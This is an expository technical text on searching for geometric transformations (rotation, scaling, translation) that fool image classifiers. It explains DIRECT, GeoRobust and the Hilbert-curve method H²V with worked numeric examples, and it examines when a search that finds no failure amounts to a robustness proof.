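In an example with invented margins, DIRECT searches rotations of one picture from −27 to 27 degrees. It first queries the unrotated picture and finds a margin of 4. It then splits the range into three boxes 18 degrees wide and queries the two new centres, finding margins of 3 at −18 degrees and 1 at 18 degrees. The boxes are the same size, so DIRECT selects the one with the lowest margin, from 9 to 27 degrees. It splits this box into thirds and finds margins of 2 at 12 degrees and −0.5 at 24 degrees.

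The network misclassifies the picture at 24 degrees. Five queries have shown that it is not robust over this range, and this conclusion needs no Lipschitz constant. The search can still continue to find out how low the margin goes. The range now consists of five boxes:

| Box (degrees) | Centre | Half-width | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −27 to −9 | −18 | 9 | 3 |
| −9 to 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 to 15 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
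| 15 to 21 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 21 to 27 | 24 | 3 | −0.5 |

For a given $K$ per degree, the lower bound is $-0.5 - 3K$ for the last box and $3 - 9K$ for the first. The two are equal at $K = 3.5/6 ≈ 0.58$. Below that value the last box has the lowest bound of all five, and above it the first box does. DIRECT selects both, so it refines the area around the failure and also examines the left part of the range, where its only query in 18 degrees returned a large margin.

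### From DIRECT to GeoRobust

Wang and colleagues adapted DIRECT to image classifiers in a program called GeoRobust. The program needs only the network's scores, so it works with any architecture.

GeoRobust produces the transformed images with a spatial transformer, a module that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015. The module takes a matrix of six numbers, computes the source position of every output pixel and applies bilinear interpolation. Wang and colleagues place it in front of the classifier, so that the margin becomes a function of the transformation parameters. The module is differentiable except at the kinks that interpolation creates, but GeoRobust does not use gradients. It relies only on the pixel values changing at a bounded rate as the parameters vary.

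The proof of this multiplies two rates. The first is how fast the interpolated value changes as the source position moves sideways. It equals a weighted average of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so with pixel values between 0 and 1 it is at most 1 per pixel of movement. The second is how fast the source position moves as a parameter changes, which the size of the image limits. For the scaling factor, Wang and colleagues derive a limit equal to the sum of the width and height, multiplied by the largest cosine of the rotation angles. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this limit can be 448 per unit, which would let a pixel turn from black to white when the scaling factor changes by 0.2 percent. The result proves that a finite constant exists, but it is too loose to use in a search. For the network itself, Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work.

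The matrix that they print for a rotation by $\gamma$, a scaling factor $\lambda$ and two shifts leaves the sines unscaled, as mentioned earlier:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda\cos\gamma & -\sin\gamma & t^{\text{hor}} \\ \sin\gamma & \lambda\cos\gamma & t^{\text{vrt}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix rotates and scales by slightly different amounts from those stated. For a stated rotation of 20 degrees and a scaling factor of 1.1, it rotates by 18.3 degrees and scales by 1.09. For 20 degrees and 0.9, it rotates by 22.0 degrees and scales by 0.91. If the experiments used this matrix, the tests that combined rotation and scaling covered a slightly different set of images from the one stated.

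Wang and colleagues tested rotation, scaling and translation but not shear, so the published results don't show how well the search finds harmful shears. The module could apply them, since its general six-number matrix covers skew (shear), according to Nextjournal's tutorial *Spatial Transformer Networks*. A shear moves each source position at a rate equal to its height above or below the centre, so the argument about finite rates also holds for shear.

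### Filling a GPU batch

GeoRobust measures the size $\sigma$ of a box as half its longest side instead of the distance from its centre to a corner. Wang and colleagues took this measure from Gablonsky's 2001 doctoral thesis, *Modifications of the DIRECT Algorithm*. It takes less computation and produces fewer distinct sizes. But DIRECT normally selects only one box of each size, so fewer sizes mean fewer queries per round. This underuses a graphics processor (GPU), which can run a batch of images through a network in little more time than a single image.

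GeoRobust therefore selects up to $\alpha$ boxes of each size. It ranks them by a score:

$$s_p = \min_{q\,:\,\sigma_q > \sigma_p} \frac{M(c_q)-M(c_p)}{\sigma_q-\sigma_p} \;-\; \max_{q\,:\,\sigma_q < \sigma_p} \frac{M(c_p)-M(c_q)}{\sigma_p-\sigma_q}.$$

The first term is the largest $K$ at which box $p$ has a bound at least as low as that of every larger box. The second is the smallest $K$ at which its bound is at least as low as that of every smaller box. Their difference is the length of the range of $K$ over which box $p$ meets both conditions. DIRECT also requires box $p$ to have the lowest margin among boxes of its own size. GeoRobust drops this requirement but keeps the condition on $\varepsilon$.

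In the worked example, $\alpha$ = 2 adds the box from −9 to 9 degrees to the two that DIRECT selects. No box is larger, so a large enough $K$ gives this one a lower bound below that of any smaller box. The box from 15 to 21 degrees is also a candidate, because its lower bound is below those of the large boxes as long as $K$ stays below 0.33. Even at that value its bound is 1 − 3 × 0.33 ≈ 0, well above the −0.5 already found, so the second condition excludes it. The next batch then has six queries, at −24, −12, −6, 6, 22 and 26 degrees, two more than DIRECT would make. The extra two take almost no time on a GPU, and DIRECT might have made them a round or two later anyway.

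### How a depth limit turns the search into a grid

Without a depth limit, DIRECT can keep refining the same small area. GeoRobust stops splitting a box once its sides have reached $3^{-D}$ of the original range, where $D$ is the depth limit. For a range of 54 degrees and $D$ = 5, the smallest box is 0.22 degrees wide. The limit forces the search to move on to other areas. It also caps the number of queries at $3^{nD}$ for $n$ parameters, the number of points in a full grid at the finest spacing.

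With a single parameter, the search can easily reach that cap. Wang and colleagues tested rotation and scaling separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with $D$ = 5 and $\alpha$ = 2, allowing 200 rounds and 2,000 queries per image. GeoRobust made 244 queries on average, about as many as the $3^5 = 243$ points in a full grid. It must have divided the whole range into the smallest boxes for almost every image, so its way of choosing boxes changed the order of the queries but hardly reduced their number.

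This also explains why the results match those of a conventional grid search with 2,000 queries. In all five tests, the share of images with a positive estimated lower bound was the same as the share that survived the grid:

| Images | Transformation | GeoRobust and grid search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 50 degrees | 98.2 percent |
| MNIST | Scaling up to 30 percent | 99.2 percent |
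| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10 degrees | 74.8 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 30 degrees | 66.4 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling up to 30 percent | 63.4 percent |

GeoRobust needed about 0.2 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. The agreement is good evidence that about 243 evenly spaced queries are enough for one parameter on these networks. It is weak evidence for the selection rule, because the rule can save a substantial share of the queries only when a full grid is much larger, as it is for combined transformations.

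One advantage of completing the grid, rather than stopping the search early, is that the simple formula for grids applies. In the worked example, a completed grid would leave no angle more than 0.11 degree from a query, so if the true Lipschitz constant were 0.4 per degree, the lowest margin found would be within 0.044 of the true minimum.

### The running estimate of the lower bound

The lowest margin found so far is an upper bound on the true minimum, since an actual transformation produces it. GeoRobust adds an estimate from below, which it updates after every round. Whenever it splits a box with centre $c$, it computes the slope between $c$ and each new query $c'$ along the same parameter:

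$$\hat K = \frac{|M(c) - M(c')|}{\text{distance between } c \text{ and } c'}.$$

It keeps the largest slope it has seen anywhere, $\hat K_{\max}$, and subtracts the greatest fall that this slope would allow within the current best box:

$$M^{*} = M(c_o) - \hat K_{\max}\,\bar\sigma_o.$$

Here $c_o$ is the centre of the box with the lowest margin so far, and $\bar\sigma_o$ is the sum of that box's half-widths, one for each parameter. The worked example has four slopes:

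| Between | Change in margin | Distance in degrees | Slope per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −18 | 1.0 | 18 | 0.056 |
| 0 and 18 | 3.0 | 18 | 0.167 |
| 18 and 12 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 18 and 24 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.250 |

The best box runs from 21 to 27 degrees. Its half-width is 3 degrees, so the estimated lower bound is −0.5 − 0.25 × 3 = −1.25, and GeoRobust would place the worst margin between −1.25 and −0.5.

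Wang and colleagues compute $\bar\sigma_o$ as half of a distance that they define as one third of a box's side, but the printed definition leaves some doubt about which box they mean. If they mean the box before the split, whose side is 18 degrees here, the result is 3 degrees, as above. If they mean the new box, whose side is 6 degrees, the result is 1 degree and the estimate is −0.75, which would allow for only the middle third of the best box. Only the first reading covers the whole box.

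Suppose the next round finds margins of 0.3 at 22 degrees and −0.7 at 26 degrees, and the other new queries give no steeper slope or lower margin. The slope between 24 and 22 degrees is 0.8/2 = 0.4, which becomes the new maximum. The best box is now 2 degrees wide and centred at 26 degrees, so the estimate is −0.7 − 0.4 × 1 = −1.1. The gap between the two bounds has shrunk from 0.75 to 0.4. However, the earlier estimate of −1.25 used a slope that was too low. With a slope of 0.4, it would have been −1.7. The formula also ignores every box except the best one.

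The printed formula has another weakness when there are several parameters, because its estimate depends on their units. Suppose the best box has half-widths of 1 degree and 1 percent of scaling, and the steepest slopes are 0.2 per degree and 0.05 per percent. Treating each parameter separately allows a fall of 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The formula multiplies the larger slope by the sum of the half-widths, which gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the scaling factor is a plain number instead of a percentage, its slope becomes 5 and its half-width 0.01, and the formula allows a fall of 5 × 1.01 = 5.05. The estimate errs on the cautious side for a given set of slopes, but the choice of units alone can make a robust image look unproven.

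### Varying the depth and the number of candidates

Wang and colleagues examined the effect of $\alpha$ and $D$ on an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, a widely used classifier with about 26 million weights. For comparison, they ran a grid search with 250,000 queries and took its lowest margin as the true minimum.

A larger $\alpha$ helped GeoRobust find the best area in fewer rounds, but significantly increased the number of queries in a fixed number of rounds. A larger $D$ brought both the lowest margin found and the estimated lower bound closer to the grid's minimum, with little extra computation. Raising both settings together, from $\alpha$ = 1 and $D$ = 5 to $\alpha$ = 3 and $D$ = 7, increased the search time from 6.9 to 16.1 seconds. The time grew more slowly than the number of queries because the GPU processed queries in batches. Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ = 2 and $D$ = 6 for their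 main ImageNet experiments.

The lowest margin stopped changing once the search had converged, while the estimated lower bound still moved whenever a new query revealed a steeper slope. The gap between them also narrows with depth, because each additional level divides the width of the smallest box by three. The amount that GeoRobust subtracts from the margin to estimate the bound shrinks by the same factor unless the slopes rise. For rotations between −20 and 20 degrees, the smallest half-width falls from 0.08 degree at $D$ = 5 to 0.009 degree at $D$ = 7. A narrow gap at high depth therefore shows that the best box is small. The comparison with the 250,000-query grid is better evidence that the search has found the right box, although the grid could also miss a lower margin between its points.

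## What changes when several transformations are combined?

A camera rarely rotates without also shifting a little or changing its distance to the scene, so rotations, shifts and changes of scale usually occur together. A classifier can label an image correctly under every rotation in a range and every shift in a range, yet misclassify it when it is both rotated and shifted. A search therefore has to cover combinations of the parameters, which takes far more queries than searching each parameter separately.

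### Effects measured one at a time

A program cannot measure the effects of a rotation and a shift on the margin separately and then add them, because bilinear interpolation alone makes the effect of one depend on the other. Suppose an output pixel coincides with an original pixel of value 0.5, and the pixels to its left and right both have the value 0.3. When the source position moves sideways by $t$ pixels in either direction, the value becomes $0.5 - 0.2|t|$. A small rotation that moves the source 0.4 pixel to the right lowers the value to 0.42, and so does a small shift that moves it 0.4 pixel to the left. Adding the two changes predicts 0.34, but the movements cancel when combined, so the value stays at 0.5.

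Combined transformations often cancel each other in part of an image. For example, a rotation moves the top and bottom halves sideways in opposite directions, while a horizontal shift moves both halves the same way. When the two are combined, their movements cancel in one half and reinforce each other in the other.

Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, work out how combining transformations affects the margin. For a smooth function, the error from adding their separate effects shrinks with the square of the transformation size and soon becomes negligible. The kinks at the pixel centres make the error shrink only in proportion to the transformation size, so it can be as large as the effect itself even for tiny transformations. The errors of different pixels may still cancel, depending on how strongly the network responds to each pixel.

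In one of their examples, a rotation $r$ and a shift $t$ each run from −1 to 1 and change the margin by

$$\frac{r-t}{4} - \left|\frac{r}{2}+t\right|.$$

Separate measurements would suggest $(r-t)/4 - |r|/2 - |t|$ instead. This expression has a minimum of −2 at $r = -1$, $t = 1$, but the margin actually changes by −1 there. The true minimum is −1.5, where $r$ and $t$ are both 1 or both −1. If the original margin is 1.2, the transformation chosen from separate measurements leaves a margin of 0.2, while the true worst transformation lowers it to −0.3 and causes a misclassification.

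Accounting for joint kinks improved predictions modestly in experiments. Bounja and Sakat predicted whether the classification by a network named ConvNeXt-Tiny would change on 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. Adding the transformations' separate effects gave the wrong prediction in 11.97 percent of cases, compared with 10.23 percent for a formula that includes the joint kinks. The 95 percent interval for the improvement is 0.93 to 2.61 percentage points. Measuring the network's response directly along each combined direction lowered the error rate slightly further, to 10.00 percent, but took more computation. In a separate search on CIFAR-10, transformations chosen with the joint formula changed 51 labels, compared with 41 for those chosen from separate effects.

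The transformations in the ImageNetV2 test were very small. With parameters between −1 and 1, they shifted a picture by at most 0.4 pixel in each direction and rotated it by about 0.15 degree. The formula describes the margin only near the original picture, and Bounja and Sakat do not claim to certify anything with it. Rotations of 20 degrees are too large for the formula, so a program has to query the classifier on combinations of transformations.

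### How the number of queries grows

The limit on GeoRobust's queries, $3^{nD}$, grows exponentially with the number of parameters $n$. At depth $D = 6$, a full search takes 729 queries with one parameter, 531,441 with two, about 387 million with three, and about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ with four. Translation counts as two parameters, one horizontal and one vertical, so rotation, scaling and translation together make four. A graphics processor that classifies 400 images per second would need more than 20 years to complete the four-parameter search for a single photograph.

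Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a search that stops early. If $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin over the rescaled parameter box, then after $T$ rounds

$$M_{\min} - \min_{\kappa \in B} M(\kappa) \;<\; K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

After 150 rounds, the lowest margin found is within 0.007$K$ of the true minimum for one parameter, but only within 0.29$K$ for four. Halving the guaranteed gap takes about twice as many rounds with one parameter and 16 times as many with four. The proof assumes that each round splits a single box. GeoRobust splits several and should do better, but splitting a fixed number of extra boxes per round does not change these factors of 2 and 16.

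### GeoRobust on ResNet50

Wang and colleagues tested how well a limited search works in practice, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 that classified 74 percent of the original test photographs correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling factors from 0.9 to 1.1, and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction, a tenth of the image's width. GeoRobust could use up to 150 rounds and 2,000 queries per image. Random choice and grid search also had 2,000 queries for a single parameter, but they had more for combinations, with up to 100,000 for grid search. Both also ran on a graphics processor, in batches of 128 images. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent, the number of queries per image and the time in seconds.

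| Transformations | Parameters | GeoRobust | Random choice | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58 / 667 / 2.4 | 58 / 2,000 / 4.8 | 58 / 2,000 / 4.7 |
| Scaling | 1 | 59 / 679 / 2.4 | 59 / 2,000 / 4.7 | 59 / 2,000 / 4.7 |
| Rotation and scaling | 2 | 54 / 1,096 / 3.8 | 56 / 4,000 / 9.6 | 56 / 5,000 / 12.1 |
| Translation | 2 | 57 / 1,046 / 3.6 | 57 / 4,000 / 9.4 | 59 / 5,000 / 11.9 |
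| Rotation and translation | 3 | 46 / 1,187 / 4.1 | 51 / 6,000 / 14.4 | 49 / 10,000 / 29.3 |
| Scaling and translation | 3 | 57 / 1,170 / 4.0 | 60 / 6,000 / 14.1 | 57 / 10,000 / 28.6 |
| All three | 4 | 46 / 1,295 / 4.5 | 49 / 8,000 / 19.1 | 46 / 100,000 / 251.3 |

With all three transformations combined, GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds to reach the same accuracy figure as the grid, which took 251.3 seconds. GeoRobust was faster because it made only 1.3 percent as many queries.

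The figures for random choice and grid search are accuracies under attack, whereas GeoRobust counts only images with a positive estimated lower bound. GeoRobust's figure for rotation and scaling is 54 percent, two points below that of grid search. The gap could therefore come from failures that grid search missed or from an overly cautious estimate.

GeoRobust's average query count rises only from 667 to 1,295 as the number of parameters increases from one to four, while the size of a full search rises by a factor of almost 400 million. The query count stays low because the search stops early. The averages are well below the limit of 2,000 queries, so the limit of 150 rounds must have ended most searches for the combined transformations. GeoRobust queries more than nine tenths of the finest grid for rotation alone, but only about one point in 218 million for all four parameters.

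The table also shows that the other methods miss failures. Adding scaling to translation cannot make an image more robust, because the larger parameter box still contains every pure translation. Yet accuracy under random choice rises from 57 to 60 percent. For at least 3 percent of the images, the 6,000 draws must have missed a harmful transformation, since 4,000 draws of translations alone had found one. The grid also misses failures, since accuracy under translation alone is 59 percent with the grid but 57 percent with random choice.

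Rotation and translation together lower accuracy much more than either does alone, but this does not prove that they interact. In the grid search, rotation alone made the classifier misclassify 16 percent of the images, translation alone 15 percent, and the two together 25 percent. The combined figure could be that high without any interaction if rotation and translation caused errors on mostly different images. Finding out how many images fail only under the combination would require results for individual images.

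### What a match with the grid shows

Wang and colleagues also compared the lowest margins found for each image. They counted an image as a match if a method's lowest margin was at or below the grid's. GeoRobust did slightly worse on translation alone than on the other transformations, and they suspect distortion from bilinear interpolation caused this.

A match means that the search found a transformation at least as harmful as every one on the grid, but a worse one may lie between the grid points. The gaps widen with each added parameter. For rotation alone, 2,000 queries can test angles 0.02 degrees apart. Spread evenly over four parameters, 100,000 queries allow about 18 values for each, so neighbouring angles are roughly 2.4 degrees apart and neighbouring shifts 2.6 pixels. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, rotating by 2.4 degrees moves the corners by more than 6 pixels. Matching such a grid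 is good evidence that GeoRobust is an efficient attack, but much weaker evidence that it has found the true minimum.

### Turning several parameters into one

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, a method that searches along a single curve through the whole multidimensional parameter box instead of dividing the box. It uses a Hilbert curve, which is continuous and passes through every point of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional box.

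The two-dimensional Hilbert curve is easy to build in steps. The first step divides a square into four equal cells and visits them in the order bottom left, top left, top right, bottom right, which traces the shape of the Greek letter Π. Each later step divides every cell into four and draws a smaller Π in it, turning some of them by 90 degrees so that the end of one lies next to the start of the next. *Using Space-Filling Curves and Fractals to Reveal Spatial and Temporal Patterns* (2025) describes this construction. The Hilbert curve is the limit of these ever finer lines as the steps repeat without end.

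With the angle on the horizontal axis and the scaling factor on the vertical one, the second step visits 16 cells in this order:

| Scaling factor | −20° to −10° | −10° to 0° | 0° to 10° | 10° to 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.00 to 1.05 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 16 |

A number $x$ between 0 and 1 now stands for a combination of angle and scaling factor. The first sixteenth of the range covers cell 1, the next sixteenth covers cell 2, and so on. A program can refine the curve only a finite number of times. According to *When and How to Canonize* (2026), the curve of order $m$ arranges $2^{mn}$ grid points in $n$ dimensions into a sequence. For four parameters and $m = 10$, that is about $10^{12}$ points, but the program only has to compute the ones it queries.

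Consecutive cells always touch in the square, but some cells that touch, such as 2 and 15, are 13 places apart in the order. If the network fails on a small region that covers parts of both, the margin along the curve has two separate dips, one near each end. The exact curve also passes through some points several times. It reaches the centre of the square, which represents the unchanged picture, at $x$ = 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. DIRECT would start by splitting the line into thirds and querying their midpoints, so it would classify the unchanged picture three times.

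### Why a Lipschitz constant no longer works

Let $p(x)$ be the point of the parameter box that the curve reaches at $x$, and let $f(x) = M(p(x))$ be the margin there. Minimising $f$ over the line is equivalent to minimising $M$ over the box, because the curve passes through every point of the box. But $f$ changes much more abruptly along the line than $M$ does across the box.

In $n$ dimensions, a small cube that takes up a share $h$ of the curve's range has a side of $h^{1/n}$, so a short step along the line can lead a long way through the box. With four parameters, a step of 0.0001 can cross about a tenth of a parameter's range, because $0.0001^{1/4} = 0.1$. The ratio of the distance in the box to the step on the line grows without limit as the step shrinks, so in general $f$ has no Lipschitz constant.

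A weaker limit does exist. *Walk on spheres and Array-RQMC* (2026) gives a bound from He and Owen for any two positions on the curve:

$$\|p(x) - p(x')\| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{n+3}\;|x-x'|^{1/n}.$$

If the margin has the Lipschitz constant $L$ over the rescaled box, multiplying by $L$ gives

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; H\,|x-x'|^{1/n}, \qquad H = 2L\sqrt{n+3}.$$

This is the Hölder condition with exponent $1/n$, and $H$ is the Hölder constant. Lera and Sergeyev (2015), in *Deterministic global optimization using space-filling curves and multiple estimates*, use it to compute a lower bound for each interval on the line. If the program has queried the midpoint $m_i$ of an interval of length $\ell_i$, the margin in that interval is at least

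$$R_i = f(m_i) - H\left(\frac{\ell_i}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

With one parameter and exponent 1, this is the standard Lipschitz bound. With two parameters, an interval must shrink to a quarter of its length to halve the amount subtracted from the margin, and with four parameters it must shrink to a sixteenth.

### Following one split

Suppose a program searches the square above and starts with the four quarters of the curve. Their midpoints correspond to the centres of the four large cells. The margins are invented:

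| Part of the curve | Angle and scaling at the midpoint | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 4 | −10°, 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Cells 5 to 8 | −10°, 1.05 | 2.6 |
| Cells 9 to 12 | 10°, 1.05 | 1.8 |
| Cells 13 to 16 | 10°, 0.95 | 0.5 |

$H$ is unknown, but the program can estimate it as the largest value of $|f(x)-f(x')|/|x-x'|^{1/2}$ among the points queried so far. The second and fourth midpoints are 0.5 apart on the line and their margins differ by 2.1, which gives 2.1/0.707 ≈ 2.97. Each quarter has a half-length of 1/8, so the program subtracts 2.97 × 0.354 ≈ 1.05 from each midpoint's margin. The estimated lower bounds are 0.95, 1.55, 0.75 and −0.55. By this estimate, only the last quarter could contain a failure, so the program splits it into four and queries the centres of cells 13 to 16.

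Suppose the program finds margins of 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. The largest ratio is now between the second quarter's midpoint and cell 16, which raises the estimate of $H$ to 3.24. The program has to recompute the old bounds with this value, which lowers those of the three unsplit quarters to 0.85, 1.45 and 0.65. The new intervals are a quarter as long, so the program subtracts only 0.57 from their margins and obtains bounds of 0.23, 0.43, 0.03 and −0.47. It would split cell 16 next, where the angle is between 10 and 20 degrees and the scaling factor is between 0.90 and 0.95.

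A constant guaranteed to be high enough would make this search much slower. The centres of the second and fourth large cells are 0.71 apart in the rescaled square, so $L$ is at least 2.1/0.71 ≈ 2.97. The general formula then gives a Hölder constant of at least 13.3, four times the estimate, which makes all the lower bounds in the example negative. With two parameters, reducing the subtracted amount to a given level would take about 17 times as many intervals. With four parameters and a constant too high by the same factor, it would take about 280 times as many.

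### Which interval to split next

Lera and Sergeyev distinguish four ways of handling the unknown constant: using a known upper limit, updating one estimate for the whole range, keeping separate estimates for different parts of the range, and considering every possible constant at once, as DIRECT does. They developed the fourth for Hölder functions, which they say had been an open problem since DIRECT was published in 1993. H²V refines an estimate as the search proceeds.

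DIRECT can be pictured as a diagram with one dot per box. The dot's horizontal position is the size of the box, and its height is the margin at the box's centre. A straight line through the dot, with the assumed Lipschitz constant as its slope, meets the vertical axis at the box's lower bound. The boxes worth splitting lie on the lower right edge of the cloud of dots. With a Hölder function, the lines become curves that can cross in many ways, and the edge no longer gives the right intervals. Lera and Sergeyev solve this by plotting $(\ell_i/2)^{1/n}$ instead of the interval length $\ell_i$, which makes the lines straight again.

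In the worked example, this rule would select two intervals. Cell 16 has the lowest bound for every $H$ below about 9.6, and the quarter with cells 9 to 12 has the lowest bound for every $H$ above that. A program that uses only its estimate of 3.24 splits only cell 16. The rule that allows all constants also selects the quarter. This protects against an estimate that is too low, but it uses queries on a region where the only known margin is 1.8.

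### Does the curve remove the exponential cost?

The Hilbert curve simplifies the search but does not make the underlying problem easier. *Efficient Lipschitzian Global Optimization of Hölder Continuous Multivariate Functions* (2023) bounds the average gap between the queried values and the optimum when searching a function with Hölder exponent $\alpha$ in $n$ dimensions. After $T$ queries, this bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-\alpha/n}$. A Lipschitz function of four parameters has $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 4$, while the same function along the Hilbert curve has $\alpha = 1/4$ and $n = 1$, so the rate is $T^{-1/4}$ in both cases. For a related reason, He and Owen expected a simulation method that sorts points along the curve to lose its advantage as the number of dimensions grows, according to *Walk on spheres and Array-RQMC*.

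The curve simplifies bookkeeping, because the program keeps a list of intervals instead of boxes with several side lengths. It also lets the program use methods designed for functions of one variable. The number of new queries per split need not depend on the number of parameters $n$, whereas DIRECT makes $2n$ queries to split a cube. These advantages can matter when the limit is a thousand queries, even though the worst case remains exponential.

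### H²V on large image and video networks

Zhang and colleagues ran H²V on vision transformers and on ImageNet classifiers from ResNet34 (about 22 million weights) to ResNet152 (about 60 million). They describe its scalability for networks of this size as state of the art. GeoRobust had already searched all four parameters on ResNet152 in 7.3 seconds per image, and on a vision transformer with 300 million weights in 10.4 seconds, so the size of the ResNets alone does not distinguish H²V. Like GeoRobust, H²V uses an estimated constant, so its findings of robustness are proofs only under additional conditions.

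Zhang and colleagues also applied H²V to large 3D networks, which process many frames of a clip together, on Kinetics and UCF101, two datasets of human action clips. They report that nobody had validated the robustness of such large video networks to geometric transformations before. Each query is slower than for a photograph because a long clip contains many times as many pixel values. But if the same rotation applies to every frame, the search still has only one angle to vary, however long the clip is.

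## When does a search that finds no failure amount to a proof?

When GeoRobust or H²V finds a transformation that fools the network, the result is certain, because anyone can check it by running the network on the transformed image. When the search ends without finding a failure, the case for robustness depends on how the network behaves at the parameter values between the queries. Wang and colleagues claim a "provable guarantee" for GeoRobust, but their theorem is about a search that can run for as long as necessary. The lower bound that GeoRobust reports when it stops depends on further assumptions that the queries alone cannot confirm.

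### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Rearranging the theorem from the previous section gives a lower bound on the margin over the whole parameter box:

$$\min_{\kappa \in B} M(\kappa) \;>\; M_{\min} - K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

The search proves robustness if the lowest margin it has found is at least $K(T+1)^{-1/n}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $n$ is the number of parameters and $K$ is the true Lipschitz constant over the rescaled box. For four parameters and 150 rounds, this threshold is about 0.29$K$.

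That threshold is high because $K$ is how far the margin would move if it changed at its steepest rate across an entire range. If the margin changes by 0.25 per degree somewhere, and the angles run from −20 to 20 degrees, $K$ is at least 10. The lowest margin found would then have to be at least 2.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would take about 160,000 rounds.

The proof tracks the largest remaining box. The true minimum lies in some box, and it is below the margin at that box's centre by at most $K$ times the longest side. With four parameters and one split per round, 27 rounds are enough to cut every side to a third of its range, but cutting every side to a ninth takes 2,214. After 150 rounds the longest side may still be a third of its range, so the bound on the gap is 0.33$K$. The formula replaces these steps with a smooth curve, so at 150 rounds it gives a slightly smaller bound than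 the proof supports.

GeoRobust splits several boxes per round, but counting its queries leads to much the same conclusion. Each query is the centre of exactly one box. The four-parameter search on ResNet50 averaged 1,295 queries, so it left an average of 1,295 boxes. Cutting every side to a ninth of its parameter's range would take $9^4$ = 6,561 boxes. At least one box must therefore still span a third of some parameter's range, such as 13 degrees of rotation or 15 pixels of shift, and GeoRobust has queried only that box's centre. The same holds at the limit of 2,000 queries, which is still below 6,561.

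The theorem also needs a number for $K$. The earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite for convolutional networks and vision transformers shows only that $K$ is finite. The search therefore converges eventually, but nobody knows how close it is to converging when the budget runs out.

### Two assumptions behind the reported bound

GeoRobust computes its lower bound with the formula that uses the largest sampled slope and the size of the best box, not with the theorem. This estimate is guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum if the largest sampled slope is at least the true Lipschitz constant and the best box contains the global minimum. Wang and colleagues state only the assumption about the box. The assumption about the slope is at least as doubtful, because a sampled slope can never exceed the true constant.

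A sound bound would use a proved constant and take the minimum over all boxes, including those with a high margin at the centre:

$$\min_{\kappa \in B} M(\kappa) \;\ge\; \min_{j}\,\bigl(M(c_j) - K\,\sigma_j\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the half-width of box $j$ and $K$ is now measured in the same units. With several parameters, the program subtracts one such product for each. Cohen and colleagues use this form for the values of single pixels, where they can prove the constant.

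### A dip between the queries

Suppose GeoRobust searches rotations from −27 to 27 degrees and finds margins of 4 at 0 degrees, 3.7 at 18 degrees and 3.8 at −18 degrees. The steepest sampled slope is 0.3/18 ≈ 0.017 per degree. The best box runs from 9 to 27 degrees, a half-width of 9, so the estimated lower bound on the margin is 3.7 − 9 × 0.3/18 = 3.55, which would make the picture comfortably robust.

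Now suppose that the margin drops from 4 at 4 degrees to −0.5 at 5 degrees, then returns to 4 at 6 degrees. The network misclassifies the picture at 5 degrees, so the estimate of 3.55 is wrong. Both assumptions fail because the true slope near the dip is 4.5 per degree, 270 times the sampled slope, and the minimum lies in the middle box rather than the best one.

With $K$ = 4.5, the sound formula gives 3.7 − 4.5 × 9 = −36.8, which is negative and so correctly proves neither robustness nor failure. If the margin never fell below 3.7, 33 evenly spaced queries would be enough for a proof with the same $K$.

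Correcting only the slope would not fix GeoRobust's formula. If the search refined the area around 18 degrees until the best box was 0.2 degree wide, even the true constant would lower the estimate by less than 0.5. The result would still be positive, regardless of how the classifier behaved at 5 degrees.

Multiplying the sampled slope by a safety factor would not help much either. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses such a factor so that the estimate exceeds the true constant as the number of queries approaches infinity, but after the three queries in the example, the factor would have to be at least 270.

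GeoRobust would normally make more than three queries. With a depth limit of 5, its finest grid has a spacing of 0.22 degrees, so a completed one-parameter search would find this dip. It could miss only a dip that fitted between two neighbouring queries, such as those at 4.89 and 5.11 degrees. The margin would then have to fall by about 40 per degree.

Such a steep fall is unlikely but not impossible. A rotation by 0.11 degree moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.04 pixel and changes pixel values by a few hundredths at most. In the noise attacks by Kamath and colleagues, changes of up to 8/255, or 0.031, fooled an ordinary network on nearly every picture, so the small size of the change doesn't rule out a dip. A dip is unlikely because a rotation changes the pixels in one fixed pattern, whereas an attacker can choose the most harmful pattern. With four parameters, the search could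 miss a much wider dip, because some boxes remain very large.

### What is known about errors in H²V

Zhang and colleagues are more open about this weakness. They concede that Hölder optimisation can in theory converge to a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall, and that the robustness result is then incorrect. They say current methods share this problem. They identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and outside these conditions they use heuristics to reduce the risk of a wrong result.

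Any search of this type that finds no failure amounts to a proof if the Hölder constant it uses is at least the true one and the program takes the lowest bound over all intervals. An estimate of the constant that is refined during the search may be too low. In the worked example on the Hilbert curve, new queries showed that the first estimate was too low.

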